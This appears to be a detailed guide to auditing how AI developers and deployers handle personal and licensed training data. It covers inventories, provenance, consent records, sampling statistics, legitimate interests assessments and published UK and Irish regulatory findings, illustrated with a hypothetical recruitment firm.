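The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to test a data inventory by selecting a sample of entries, which must include some personal and sensitive data, and checking that the organisation recorded them correctly. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* add that each entry should give the dataset's source, purpose, sensitivity and retention period. The inventory should also let someone trace sensitive data from its source through training and testing to the deployed model.

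Under the guidelines, auditors look for datasets missing from the inventory by checking its completeness across all AI development environments and reviewing how the provider finds personal information in its training data, for example by automated scanning. An auditor can also choose files from storage, or files listed in the settings of a training run, and look for them in the inventory. If a file has no entry, the inventory is incomplete, however accurate its existing entries are.

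The data controls in ISO/IEC 42001 (Annex A.7) cover management, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation. The organisation must document how it acquired and selected its data, and the criteria and methods for preparing it. For quality, it must go beyond documentation and ensure that the data meets its quality requirements. For provenance, it must "define and document a process for recording the provenance" of data over the life of the data and the system. Under the guidance, organisations should also consider whether they need measures to verify the recorded provenance.

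An organisation could follow that guidance and still decide not to check a seller's account of where data came from. That would be reasonable for a public table of postcodes, but for a file of professional profiles it would leave the most important claim untested. Schellman's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024), an article from a compliance assessment firm, turns the A.7 controls into questions for companies but leaves this one as open as the standard does. It presents the controls mainly as protection against unreliable or biased output, which is understandable because a company usually notices bad output sooner than a missing permission.

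Galdon Clavell asks for the origin and context of the sources and the reasons for choosing them. She also asks whether the organisation keeps version control for its datasets. This matters for provenance because a company may clean or extend a dataset many times under the same name. If Northmoor documented the origin of version 2 of its profiles but trained on version 5, the auditor would need to know what Northmoor had added in between.

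### Retention, deletion and access

The ICO's controls on data minimisation, the principle of using no more personal data than necessary, begin with a "review of personal data relevance at each stage of system development". The toolkit suggests tests, such as checking whether a postcode would give the same result as a whole address. Northmoor could retrain its ranking model without street addresses and compare the rankings. If they barely changed, it would be hard to justify keeping the addresses. Inspectors also check that the organisation has a way to find and delete unnecessary duplicates, which otherwise tend to remain after the original is deleted.

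Under the toolkit, an organisation should have a schedule of how long it keeps each kind of data and evidence that it deletes data on time, such as destruction logs or certificates. It should treat a missed deletion as an incident. If a system cannot delete data permanently, the organisation should lock down access to the data or anonymise it. The Cloud Security Alliance extends retention policies to prompts, model outputs and training logs, which a schedule written for paper files or ordinary databases could easily omit. Its guidelines for model providers also cover old model versions and data from experiments.

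Deletion also removes evidence that an auditor may want. Once Northmoor deletes a rejected applicant's CV, nobody can inspect it to see whether it should have been in the training data. The ICO asks whether the organisation has considered that it may need to reproduce results later. Galdon Clavell asks whether it has a policy for keeping a sample of training data for audit, with minimal risk to the people in the sample. A company could instead keep the inventory entry, the legal ground and the deletion record, which would expose less of the data but give an auditor less information about it.

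The IIA has the most practical suggestions for testing access. Auditors can inspect access lists and monitoring tools, then use data analysis to find unusual patterns, such as someone opening sensitive records outside business hours or uploading duplicates to an unapproved repository. Access logs show which account opened a file and when, but they cannot show what the person did with a copy afterwards. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires event logs, at least while the system is in use, but those record how the AI system operates. They might show that the tool ranked an applicant, but not that an engineer copied the applicant's CV.

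The IIA notes that privacy law may restrict auditors' own access to personal data, so they may have to use anonymised or synthetic data, or rely on system settings. This limits what they can find. For example, they could use invented CVs to test whether Northmoor's deletion script works, but they would need the real files to find anyone it had missed.

### The main controls

| Control | Failure it prevents | Evidence of design | Evidence of operation | Programmes with the clearest requirement |
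|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data inventory | The company does not know that it holds a dataset | Procedure that names an owner and the details to record | Sampled entries that match the files, and sampled files that have entries | Cloud Security Alliance, ICO, ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Recorded legal ground | Engineers train on personal data without a valid reason | Register with a ground for each processing activity | Dated assessments and notices that precede the processing | ICO, Galdon Clavell |
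| Supplier due diligence | The company buys data that the seller had no right to supply | Questionnaire and approval rules for purchases | Completed checks with the seller's answers and follow-up questions | ICO, Cloud Security Alliance, IIA |
| Licence register | A team uses data beyond its licence or after expiry | Register of permitted uses, restrictions and expiry dates | Signed licences that match the actual training runs | None by name; Galdon Clavell asks for reuse permissions |
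| Restriction on reuse | Data collected for one purpose quietly serves another | Rule that a new use needs a compatibility assessment and approval | Approvals that predate the new use, and examples of refusals | ICO, Galdon Clavell, Cloud Security Alliance |
| Retention and deletion | Data survives after the reason for keeping it has ended | Schedule that covers copies, prompts and logs | Deletion records, and a search for overdue files | ICO, Cloud Security Alliance, Galdon Clavell |
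| Access logs | Someone opens or copies data without permission | Settings that record each user, file and time | Log entries that someone reviewed, with action on odd ones | IIA, Cloud Security Alliance |

### What a certificate or an audit report attests to

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Northmoor's vendor shows that an assessor found the vendor's management system to meet the standard. That system may cover only part of the company, so Northmoor should check whether it includes the team that trains the language model. Under the standard, organisations need not use all the controls in Annex A and may design their own. A vendor that left out the provenance control, for reasons the assessor accepted, could therefore hold the same certificate as one that traced every source. Vendors record their choice of controls in a statement of applicability, which is worth requesting along with the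 certificate.

A regulator's audit tests legal compliance more directly, because the inspectors compare what the organisation does with its legal duties. But it covers only the agreed areas and the evidence the inspectors sampled over a limited period. A good rating for lawful basis in March would not cover a dataset that engineers added in June. Galdon Clavell distinguishes an audit that a controller runs to show accountability from an inspection by a supervisory authority, which may be looking for evidence of an infringement. The ICO presents its audits as mainly educational, though it reserves the right to take enforcement action in the rare case that it finds a serious breach.

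Neither a certificate nor a regulator's report establishes that every record is lawful. Suppose Northmoor trained its model on 20,000 CVs, and an auditor picked forty at random and found a valid legal ground for each. Even if 7% of the CVs, or 1,400, lacked one, the auditor would still draw a clean sample of forty about one time in twenty. If the auditor picked the forty by judgement, perhaps because they looked risky, this calculation would not apply, which is one reason the IIA tells auditors to state clearly which kind of sample they used.

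## What completed audits and regulatory reviews found

Regulators in the UK and Ireland have published three sets of findings on how AI companies handle personal data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited suppliers of recruitment tools. It also pressed the leading developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on, to change their practices. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises many large technology firms for the EU, reviewed five years of its own dealings with them over AI. Only the recruitment work was an audit in the usual sense, and its findings are the most detailed.

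### The ICO's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants, and it published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). Some tools searched databases of potential candidates, some scored CVs, and others assessed applicants through games or interview answers. The ICO left out generative AI and biometric tools, so a similar audit of Northmoor would have covered its ranking model but not its summaries.

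All the companies agreed to take part. The ICO does not say how many there were, how it chose them or whether others declined. Companies that expected to do badly had reason to decline, so the participants may have been more careful than the rest of the market. But the ICO may have approached companies it was already worried about, which would bias the results the other way.

ICO audits normally vary in scope, but here the inspectors covered the same ten areas at every company to identify common themes. They made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The ICO groups the most common recommendations under seven headings: fairness, transparency, data minimisation and purpose limitation, impact assessments, controller and processor roles, processing instructions, and lawful basis. The fairness heading is mainly about how well the tools work, while the other six concern what data the companies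 held, why they held it and what they told people about it.

The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3%, or about nine, in part, and rejected none. This shows that they were willing to cooperate, but accepting a recommendation is easier than implementing it, especially when the regulator can also take enforcement action. The ICO later followed up with certain companies that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing the recommendations". This does not confirm that they had finished, and the ICO describes no such check on the other companies.

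For most findings, the ICO gives only a rough indication of how common a practice was:

| Finding | How many providers, in the ICO's words |
|---|---|
| Used applicants' data to train, test or maintain the tool | "The majority" |
| Could not show that this use was compatible with the original purpose | "Many cases" |
| Used the data to develop other products as well | "Several cases" |
| Guessed applicants' characteristics instead of asking | "Several" |
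| Intended to keep a candidate database indefinitely | "Several" |
| Stored less essential data in candidate databases, such as photos | "A small number" |
| Completed an impact assessment before using the tool on personal data | "The majority" |

Readers can't turn these words into rates without knowing the number of companies. The case studies don't help, because the ICO reuses its labels. "Organisation A" runs a candidate database in one case study and sells game-based assessments in another, so the worst findings could come from one company or several.

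### Collecting too much and keeping it too long

The ICO says in its executive summary that it was concerned to find tools that collected "far more personal information than was needed". Its detailed findings are milder, reporting that most providers had worked out the minimum data their tool required and generally collected only names, contact details, work experience, skills and qualifications. One provider also limited the job history it collected to ten years.

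The more serious problems were at companies that built databases of potential candidates. They scraped profiles in bulk from job-networking sites and social media, or bought scraped profiles from a data vendor. Some combined information from millions of people's profiles. These people had not applied for a job through the tool, and the ICO found they rarely knew what had happened to their information.

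One of these companies said in its privacy notice that it kept profiles for a year. But it restarted the year whenever it added information to a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. An auditor who confirmed only that the company had a one-year rule and deleted some profiles would have missed this. Checking when the company first collected each of a few dozen profiles would have exposed it.

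The same company had bought profiles without checking where the vendors got them, or whether its own use was compatible with the original purpose of collection. Northmoor is in much the same position with its profiles from "public and partner sources". The ICO recommended that companies assess compatibility before they use such data and record the arrangements in a contract or written agreement. Some providers had no agreement with the job-networking or social media sites confirming that the information was collected lawfully.

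Several providers also created personal data that applicants had never supplied. To test their tools for bias, they guessed people's gender and ethnicity, often from their names. A guess about someone's ethnicity is still special category data, but the providers did not always treat it as such, and they often did not tell the applicants. The ICO also found that the guesses were not reliable enough to test for bias, because they worked only for broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian". One company let recruiters filter candidates by guessed gender and ethnicity instead of using the guesses to reduce bias. An auditor who finds data labelled "for bias testing" should therefore check which other features of the product can read it.

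### Reusing applicants' data for training

Almost all the providers had trained and tested their tools on candidate data they had already collected from recruiters. Most had built a single model from all their customers' data. Before training, they usually anonymised the data or pseudonymised it by replacing names and other direct identifiers with codes. The ICO reminds providers that pseudonymised data is still personal data. An auditor would need to check which of the two a provider had actually done, because data protection law doesn't apply to truly anonymous data.

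In many cases, the providers could not show that training was compatible with the purpose for which they had collected the data. Some of the training may well have been compatible, but the accountability rule in Article 5(2) requires the company to be able to demonstrate it. The providers also did not always mention training in their privacy policies, which made it harder for applicants to object.

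Some providers avoided pooling applicants' data across customers. They developed a basic tool without any personal data, then gave each recruiter a separate version trained only on that recruiter's applicants and instructions. The ICO presents this as good practice but gives no figures comparing the accuracy of separate and shared models. The approach would suit large employers better than small ones, which might have too few applicants to train on. Still, it shows that providers did not need to pool applicants' data, at least for tools that grade written applications.

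### Controllers that called themselves processors

A processor relies on the controller's legal ground, so a company that wrongly considers itself a processor may never look for one of its own. The ICO found several providers in this position. One had built a candidate database and trained its search tool before it had any clients. Its contracts named the recruiters as controllers and the company as their processor, so it had identified no legal ground for building the database or training the tool. The ICO pointed out that recruiters could not have controlled processing done before they hired the company. An auditor can apply the same reasoning by comparing the dates of the first training run and the earliest customer contract.

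Confusion about roles also left applicants uninformed. One provider's privacy policy referred applicants to the recruiter's policy, which referred them back to the provider's. The provider was acting as a controller when it prepared their applications for training and guessed their characteristics from their names. An auditor who read either policy alone might have found it adequate.

Providers that accepted they were controllers generally relied on legitimate interests, but they had not always completed the written assessment. One company asked applicants for consent when it used the tool for its own hiring, but if they refused, it used their data anyway and relied on legitimate interests. The ICO told the company that this does not comply with the law. Even if the consent forms were well worded, an auditor would still have needed to check what happened to applicants who refused.

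Most providers had completed an impact assessment before they used the tool on personal data, but some had written theirs afterwards or "just prior to the audit", and some assessments had no date. This shows a weakness of announced audits, because providers can prepare documents once they know an audit is coming. One company had not reviewed its assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool. Almost no provider had asked the public about the intended use, although the ICO regards this as a way to find out whether people would reasonably expect it.

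### The Irish review of 180 products

According to the Data Protection Commission (2026), its staff engaged with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Airbnb, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The products ranged from language models and recommender systems to age checks and facial recognition. Staff assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments, descriptions of safeguards and compliance documents.

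The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this work as voluntary and separate from the regulator's formal inquiries. The aim is to influence a product before the company starts processing personal data with it. The regulator's staff therefore comment mostly on what a company plans to do, rather than on what it has done, which is what auditors usually examine. Their findings are better evidence of how controls are designed than of how they operate.

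Although engagement is voluntary, the DPC started 57% of its supervisory engagements in 2025 and companies started 43%, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary. The 1,222 engagements covered all subjects, and 498 were with multinational technology companies. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* states that AI accounts for 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers. Generative AI, which the ICO left out of its recruitment audits, accounts for 79% of that AI work.

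Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that 72% of "decisions" by the supervision staff of the Data Protection Commission (DPC) involved transparency issues. But decisions come from formal inquiries, which are separate from supervision, and most of these supervision engagements ended in recommendations. The DPC itself charts the issues cited in its AI-related recommendations, so the 72% is most likely a share of those. It should not be read as a share of the 180 products or of the companies, and it doesn't measure how many AI products have poor privacy notices. A single product may have drawn several recommendations, while a product that raised no concerns would have drawn none.

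Some of the companies had reasons for saying little. The DPC gives the example of AI that detects fraud, which criminals might evade if they knew how it worked. It accepts that companies believed such reasons were legitimate, but told them that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand.

Woollacott reports that some companies' privacy notices were hard to find, some were not directed at users, and some were written for features that the people concerned never used. Northmoor could make a similar mistake by describing its ranking tool on a corporate web page that applicants have no reason to visit. An auditor could check for this by filling in the application form as an applicant would and noting whether the explanation appears before submission.

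In one successful engagement, the DPC raised concerns about transparency and retention periods in a chatbot run by Etsy, an online marketplace. Arthur Cox reports that Etsy responded by adding a link to its Help Centre and an explicit reference to retention. The new wording is publicly visible, but confirming that Etsy deletes the chats on time would require access to its systems.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) says its engagement has brought "significant improvements" in lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. The DPC is judging its own work, and changes made to a product before launch are hard for outsiders to see because they never saw the original plan. The work is continuing. The regulator says in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, that it has been in talks with several technology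 companies about agents and related model training.

### The UK's supervision of foundation-model developers

In December 2024 the ICO published the results of a consultation on generative AI that drew more than 200 responses. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024), the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, wrote that the regulator had found "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data. In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise generative AI developers directly.

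The ICO selected eleven companies. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents*, lists the criteria as the risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of higher-risk training data. These criteria are sensible for a regulator with limited staff, but they make the group unrepresentative. The results therefore provide little evidence about smaller developers, whose compliance could be better or worse.

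On 8 October 2026 the Information Commission, the ICO's successor, announced that ten of the eleven had made changes or committed to make them. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ten do not include Elon Musk's xAI, the developer that gave the regulator most cause for concern. The regulator had paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation, still under way, into the company's Grok chatbot. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the regulator is also investigating X, the social media company. Both investigations concern the use of personal data in relation to Grok and its potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos.

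The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users and now explains the separate purposes for which it processes personal data during model development. Apple has said it will add details to its privacy documents and legitimate interests assessment, including its purposes for processing training data, safety measures and exclusion filters.

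The headline figure of ten counts both Anthropic's completed change and Apple's promised one. Both are changes to documents. Once Apple has revised its assessment, an auditor will be able to confirm that the document describes the filters, but would have to run data through them to find out whether they work. The regulator says it is monitoring the companies' progress. In some earlier cases, it obtained more than new wording. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), published in January, reports that the regulator's work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta led to changes that included stopping some processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations.

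Poireault reports that the regulator expects developers to identify a lawful basis for training, provide meaningful transparency, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. An auditor could use these expectations as criteria, but meeting them may not be enough to comply with the law. In a statement quoted by Privacy Laws & Business, the regulator acknowledged that current methods of training foundation models create "technical challenges" for compliance. It is raising the problem with the government.

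One difficulty is special category data, such as information about people's health, religion or sexuality. A developer that collects text from across the web is likely to pick up such data even if it does not want it. The law forbids using it unless one of a list of conditions applies, and Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that none of them fits model training neatly. A developer could keep every promise it made to the regulator and still have this problem. If Northmoor's vendor is one of the ten, Northmoor's auditor should not treat the vendor's commitments as evidence that its training was lawful. The regulator did not declare the training lawful or unlawful.

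### Where the findings agree

The main fault in all three sets of findings was that companies did not tell people clearly enough how AI systems used their data. Recruitment providers left AI training out of their privacy policies, the DPC's recommendations focused mainly on transparency, and the UK regulator obtained changes from foundation-model developers that included clearer information. The legal ground for training was another shared concern. Some recruitment providers had no legitimate interests assessment, Apple has promised to expand its own, and the DPC calls the use of legitimate interests for training a critical area of focus.

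This is weaker confirmation than it first appears, because six of the ten developers in the UK programme (Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are also on the DPC's list, and the two regulators apply closely related laws. The faults they found most often are also the easiest to find in documents that a company supplies. An inspector can see that a privacy policy does not mention training, but would need the training files or a complete list of them to discover that a company trained on a dataset it never disclosed. The ICO names policies, interviews and supporting documents as the key elements of its recruitment audits, and does not mention sampling the training data. Poor transparency may therefore not be the most common fault, even though the regulators found it most often.

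The findings are more convincing as evidence of faults than as evidence of good practice. The companies supplied most of the documents themselves, and many took part voluntarily, so they had every opportunity to present themselves well. The ICO reported that most recruitment providers reused applicants' data for training, and the companies had no obvious reason to invent that. But a company whose documents showed no faults might have had none, or might have had a problem that its documents did not record.

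These audits and reviews hardly cover licensed data, because copyright is mostly outside a data protection regulator's remit. Even on personal data, regulators have published little about whether the promised changes worked. At a recruitment company, the ICO's successor could test this by selecting fifty applicants whose CVs are in the latest training set and checking what the company told each of them before training began.

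## Checking consent and other legal grounds

An auditor can start from the training files and ask which legal ground covers the use of each person's data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds, and the two that matter most for AI training are consent and legitimate interests. Consent depends on what each person agreed to, so an auditor can check it one record at a time. A claim of legitimate interests depends on the company's reasoning about everybody in the dataset, so the auditor has to examine that reasoning and check whether the company did what it promised.

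### What valid consent requires

Article 4 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so a pre-ticked box does not count. Article 7 adds conditions. The controller must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. A request for consent within a longer document, such as an application form, must stand out from the rest and use plain language. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Consent is also suspect if a company makes it a condition of a service that does not need the data.

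Northmoor's main difficulty is with "freely given". The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) call it "problematic" for employers to rely on consent from current or future employees, who may fear the consequences of refusing. The guidelines allow exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences at all, such as when an employer lets a film crew into the office and gives equivalent desks elsewhere to staff who don't want to appear.

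Northmoor could argue that training is a similar case, because the model will rank later applicants and a recruiter can assess a current applicant's CV without using it for training. The argument would be more convincing if recruiters could not see who had refused. An auditor can check that on a recruiter's screen, and can also compare how often applicants who agreed and those who refused got interviews, though a gap might have other causes. The EDPB's guidelines do not bind the UK regulator, but UK law defines consent in the same words as EU law.

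### What a usable consent record holds

The GDPR does not prescribe a format for consent records. The EDPB expects a controller to be able to show how and when it obtained consent and what it told the person at the time. For consent given online, it suggests keeping details of the session, a description of the consent process at the time, and a copy of the information shown. Pointing to a correctly configured website is not enough, because a screenshot of the current form cannot prove what the person saw when they consented.

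The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2020 in a case about Orange România, a telecoms company whose contracts stated that customers had agreed to let it keep copies of their identity documents. Staff had ticked the consent box before customers signed. According to lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)*, the ruling means a company must record the circumstances clearly enough to show that the person actively agreed.

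| Detail | Usable entry for a Northmoor applicant | Entry that proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Who | An applicant number that also appears in the training files | An email address that engineers stripped from the training copy |
| When | 14 May 2024, 10:32 | "2024 intake" |
| Wording | A stored copy of the form in use that day | A link to the current form |
| Purpose | Training software that ranks job applicants | "Recruitment purposes" |
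| Withdrawal | 10 May 2026, and the date engineers received it | No entry, because someone deleted the record |

The applicant number is easy to overlook. Engineers often remove names and addresses before training, which protects applicants but can make it impossible to match a CV to a consent entry. Northmoor could keep a separate key linking the two and restrict access to it.

Deleting the whole entry when someone withdraws consent also leaves Northmoor unable to show that its earlier training was lawful or to check that the person's CV is missing from the next training run. The EDPB says the duty to prove consent lasts as long as the processing does. After that, a company should keep the proof only as long as strictly necessary to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims.

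### From the training files to the consent log

The auditor first needs the training snapshot, an unaltered copy of the files that engineers used for one training run. Suppose Northmoor's snapshot dates from 3 March 2026 and holds 20,000 CVs. Since January 2023, its application form has had an optional box where applicants can agree to let Northmoor train its ranking software on their CVs. Northmoor says every applicant in the snapshot ticked it.

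The auditor has a computer draw 59 CVs at random and looks up each applicant in the consent log. A CV without an entry fails, and so does one whose applicant agreed only after training began. The auditor then reads the wording that each applicant saw and compares it with what Northmoor did. An applicant who agreed to let Northmoor keep a CV for future vacancies did not agree to training. If engineers later used the same snapshot for a tool that predicts how soon employees will resign, even consent to the original training would not cover it. The EDPB considers consent no longer valid once the processing has changed considerably.

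A sample drawn from the consent log would miss anyone without an entry. The auditor could draw 59 entries, find them all in order, and learn nothing about the CVs that an engineer copied from an old folder without asking anyone, because those CVs are not in the log. The log is still the easier source to sample, since it is tidy and the company will gladly provide it.

If the applicant numbers match, a script can compare all 20,000 CVs with the log, so nobody has to estimate how many lack an entry. Sampling is still useful for checking what the script cannot, such as whether an entry belongs to the right J. Murphy. It also finds people the log was not designed to cover, such as referees. A CV that names two referees contains personal data about three people, but the applicant can consent only for themselves. Northmoor needs another legal ground for using the referees' details, or it should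 remove them before training.

### What 59 CVs can establish

If all 59 CVs pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the CVs in the snapshot lack valid consent. If 5% did lack it, each CV drawn would have a 95% chance of passing, and the chance of all 59 passing would be 0.95^59, or about 0.048, which is just under the 5% that 95% confidence allows. In a snapshot of 20,000, nearly 1,000 CVs could still lack consent.

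The calculation hardly changes with the size of the dataset. The same 59 clean records would support the same percentage for ten million records, of which 5% is 500,000. An auditor who wants a lower limit has to draw many more:

| Records drawn, with no failures | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures that could remain in ten million records |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | up to 500,000 |
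| 299 | 1% | up to 100,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | up to 10,000 |

Now suppose two of the 59 fail. One CV came from a recruitment agency and has no consent entry, and the other belongs to an applicant who agreed only to hear about future vacancies. Two in 59 is 3.4%, but the upper bound rises to about 10.3%, or roughly 2,060 CVs. Northmoor may offer to delete the two CVs and ask for a clean result. The auditor should refuse, because finding two in the sample means there are probably others like them.

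A random sample can also miss a small group of records that share a fault. If 400 of the 20,000 CVs came through agencies, a sample of 59 would contain none of them about 30% of the time. If the auditor finds one agency CV without consent, it would be better to check all 400 than to draw another 59 from the whole snapshot.

These percentages describe only the records. If refusing put applicants at a disadvantage, all 20,000 consents could be invalid even with a perfect log.

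### Following withdrawals forward

To check withdrawals, the auditor searches later training data for the people who withdrew. Suppose that 35 applicants withdrew between the March snapshot and the next one, taken on 1 September. The auditor searches the September snapshot for all 35, including duplicates and alternative spellings, and records a fault if any of them appear. Their presence in the March snapshot is not a fault, because under Article 7 a withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

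The list of 35 may be incomplete. Some applicants will have written to a recruiter instead of using the official form, so the auditor should search recruiters' inboxes too. The auditor should also submit a test application and then try to withdraw consent. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival whose customers agree to marketing with one click but have to phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw consent. This does not comply with Article 7, even though the call is free.

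Northmoor may keep a withdrawn CV in its HR system if it has a separate reason and legal ground, such as defending a discrimination claim, so the auditor has to look in the training files. If consent was defective, Northmoor also can't switch to legitimate interests afterwards. The EDPB calls this unfair to people who were told they had a choice. One recruitment provider in the ICO's audits made this switch when applicants refused consent. It is harder to decide what should happen to a model that has already been trained on a withdrawn CV.

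### Checking a legitimate interests assessment

Since consent is so doubtful in hiring, Northmoor might do better to rely on legitimate interests from the start. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since 10 November, set three conditions for this ground, all of which must be met. The company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override its own. The company has to assess and document all three before it starts processing the data, usually in its legitimate interests assessment (LIA).

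The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated and real. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's DPC requested, gives developing a chatbot to assist users as a possible example. Northmoor could state its interest as "to rank warehouse applicants consistently and faster". "To support innovation" would be too vague for anyone to judge which data it required.

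To check necessity, the auditor looks for evidence that Northmoor tried something less intrusive, such as training on fewer years of CVs or removing employers' names. If nobody ran the comparison, Northmoor hasn't supported its claim that it needs complete CVs. The balancing test leaves more room for judgement because it depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who applied to drive a forklift in 2019 probably expected a recruiter to read their CV, but not that it would affect how software ranked other applicants years later.

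The company that benefits from the training also writes the LIA, so it is unsurprising if the balance favours the company. An auditor may be reluctant to overrule the company's judgement, but can check the facts behind it. If Northmoor's LIA says that the CVs contain no health data, the auditor can search the snapshot for words such as "diabetes" and "sick leave".

Companies often tip the balancing test in their favour by promising safeguards, which the EDPB calls mitigating measures. Examples in its opinion include replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, leaving a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on it, and letting people report that a model has reproduced their data. Measures that the GDPR already requires, such as data minimisation, do not count as mitigation.

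The auditor needs evidence that each promise was kept. If Northmoor says that it replaced email addresses, the auditor can search the snapshot for anything formatted as an address and compare the results with the list of fake ones. If it promised to wait 60 days after notifying applicants, the auditor can compare the date of the notice with the start of training. To test a filter, the auditor can add records with known contents and run it again. The auditor can also check the filter's logs. If a log shows no removals from 20,000 CVs, it is more likely that the filter was off than that there was nothing to remove.

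People also have a right to object under Article 21, for reasons connected with their own situation. The company must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. The opinion suggests going further and offering an unconditional opt-out before processing begins. An auditor can follow objections into the next snapshot, as with withdrawals, and should also read a sample of those the company rejected. If nobody has objected, the auditor should check whether applicants could find the objection form.

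### When the original training was unlawful

If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or temporarily restrict its processing. According to the opinion, they can also order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that is impossible, they can order the deletion of the whole dataset or even the model, if this is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. If Northmoor can identify exactly which CVs lack valid consent, it may be able to retrain the ranking model instead of having to delete it.

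How an earlier breach affects later use of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who is using it. If the model still contains personal data and the original developer is using it, regulators decide case by case. A developer that relies on legitimate interests to run the model has to include the earlier breach in its new balancing test. According to a footnote in the opinion, national law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

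Northmoor did not train the language model that writes its summaries, but the EDPB expects a company that deploys another's model to make an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. This includes checking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data. Northmoor's auditor would look for a dated record showing that the company made these checks before it started using the model, and for evidence that it has repeated them since. A provider's formal declaration that its high-risk system complies with EU data protection law is useful evidence, but it is not conclusive.

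The EDPB considers that if a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to operating it, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use. Regulators could still penalise the training itself. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about people in its training data, through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Developers have a strong incentive to call their models anonymous, but the EDPB says that asserting it is not enough, so the auditor should ask for the tests behind the claim.

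### Scraped data

Unlike Northmoor's applicants, who know that it has their CVs, people whose web pages end up in a training set usually don't know it. In July 2026 the EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation. The consultation closed on 30 October, and the text may still change. The draft covers private companies that scrape the web to train generative AI, hire someone to do it, or reuse a scraped dataset.

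The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work for scraping, because a scraper has no relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot identify them all. Putting something on a public page is not consent to scraping, and neither is the absence of a website's opt-out signal. The most likely ground is therefore legitimate interests. In the board's examples, a company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no steps against misuse cannot rely on this ground. A developer of a text system generally can if it uses only freely accessible sources that people manifestly made public, leaves out copyright material whose owners have objected, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in its privacy policy.

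An auditor could test the claims in that second example. For instance, to check that the sources were freely accessible, the auditor could try to open a sample of scraped addresses without logging in, though a site may have changed its settings since it was scraped.

Companies can sometimes publish a general notice instead of informing everyone individually. The draft allows this for a very large collection of posts going back 20 years, with no names attached and no practical way to contact the writers. It does not allow it when the company has collected the full names and email addresses of 5,000 members of a closed group. Before accepting that individual notices would have taken disproportionate effort, an auditor should ask what contact details the developer held.

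### Special category data picked up by accident

Scraping also picks up special category data that the developer did not mean to collect. Using it requires both an ordinary legal ground and an exception to the prohibition in Article 9, and no exception fits model training well. The EDPB bases its proposed solution on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applied to a search engine operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator had to check a link to sensitive data when someone asked for the link to be removed.

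The EDPB thinks that similar reasoning may protect an AI developer if four conditions hold:

- The processing has relevant similarities to a search engine's.
- The sensitive data is incidental and left over despite efforts to avoid it.
- It is difficult or impossible to know in advance whether, and how much of, the data is sensitive.
- The developer takes measures within its power to keep the data from spreading.

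The similarity to a search engine may be the hardest to show, because its operator can remove a link, while a developer cannot easily remove a diagnosis from a trained model. The board warns against treating the ruling as a general exemption.

It expects developers to filter out sensitive data before collecting it, delete any they find afterwards, test whether anyone can extract it from the model, and monitor the finished system's answers. They must also verify regularly that these measures work, which should produce the evidence an auditor needs. If 1% of ten million scraped pages mention someone's health and a filter catches 95% of those, it would still miss 5,000 pages. A filter log would show only the 95,000 removals, so the auditor would also need to sample the pages that got through.

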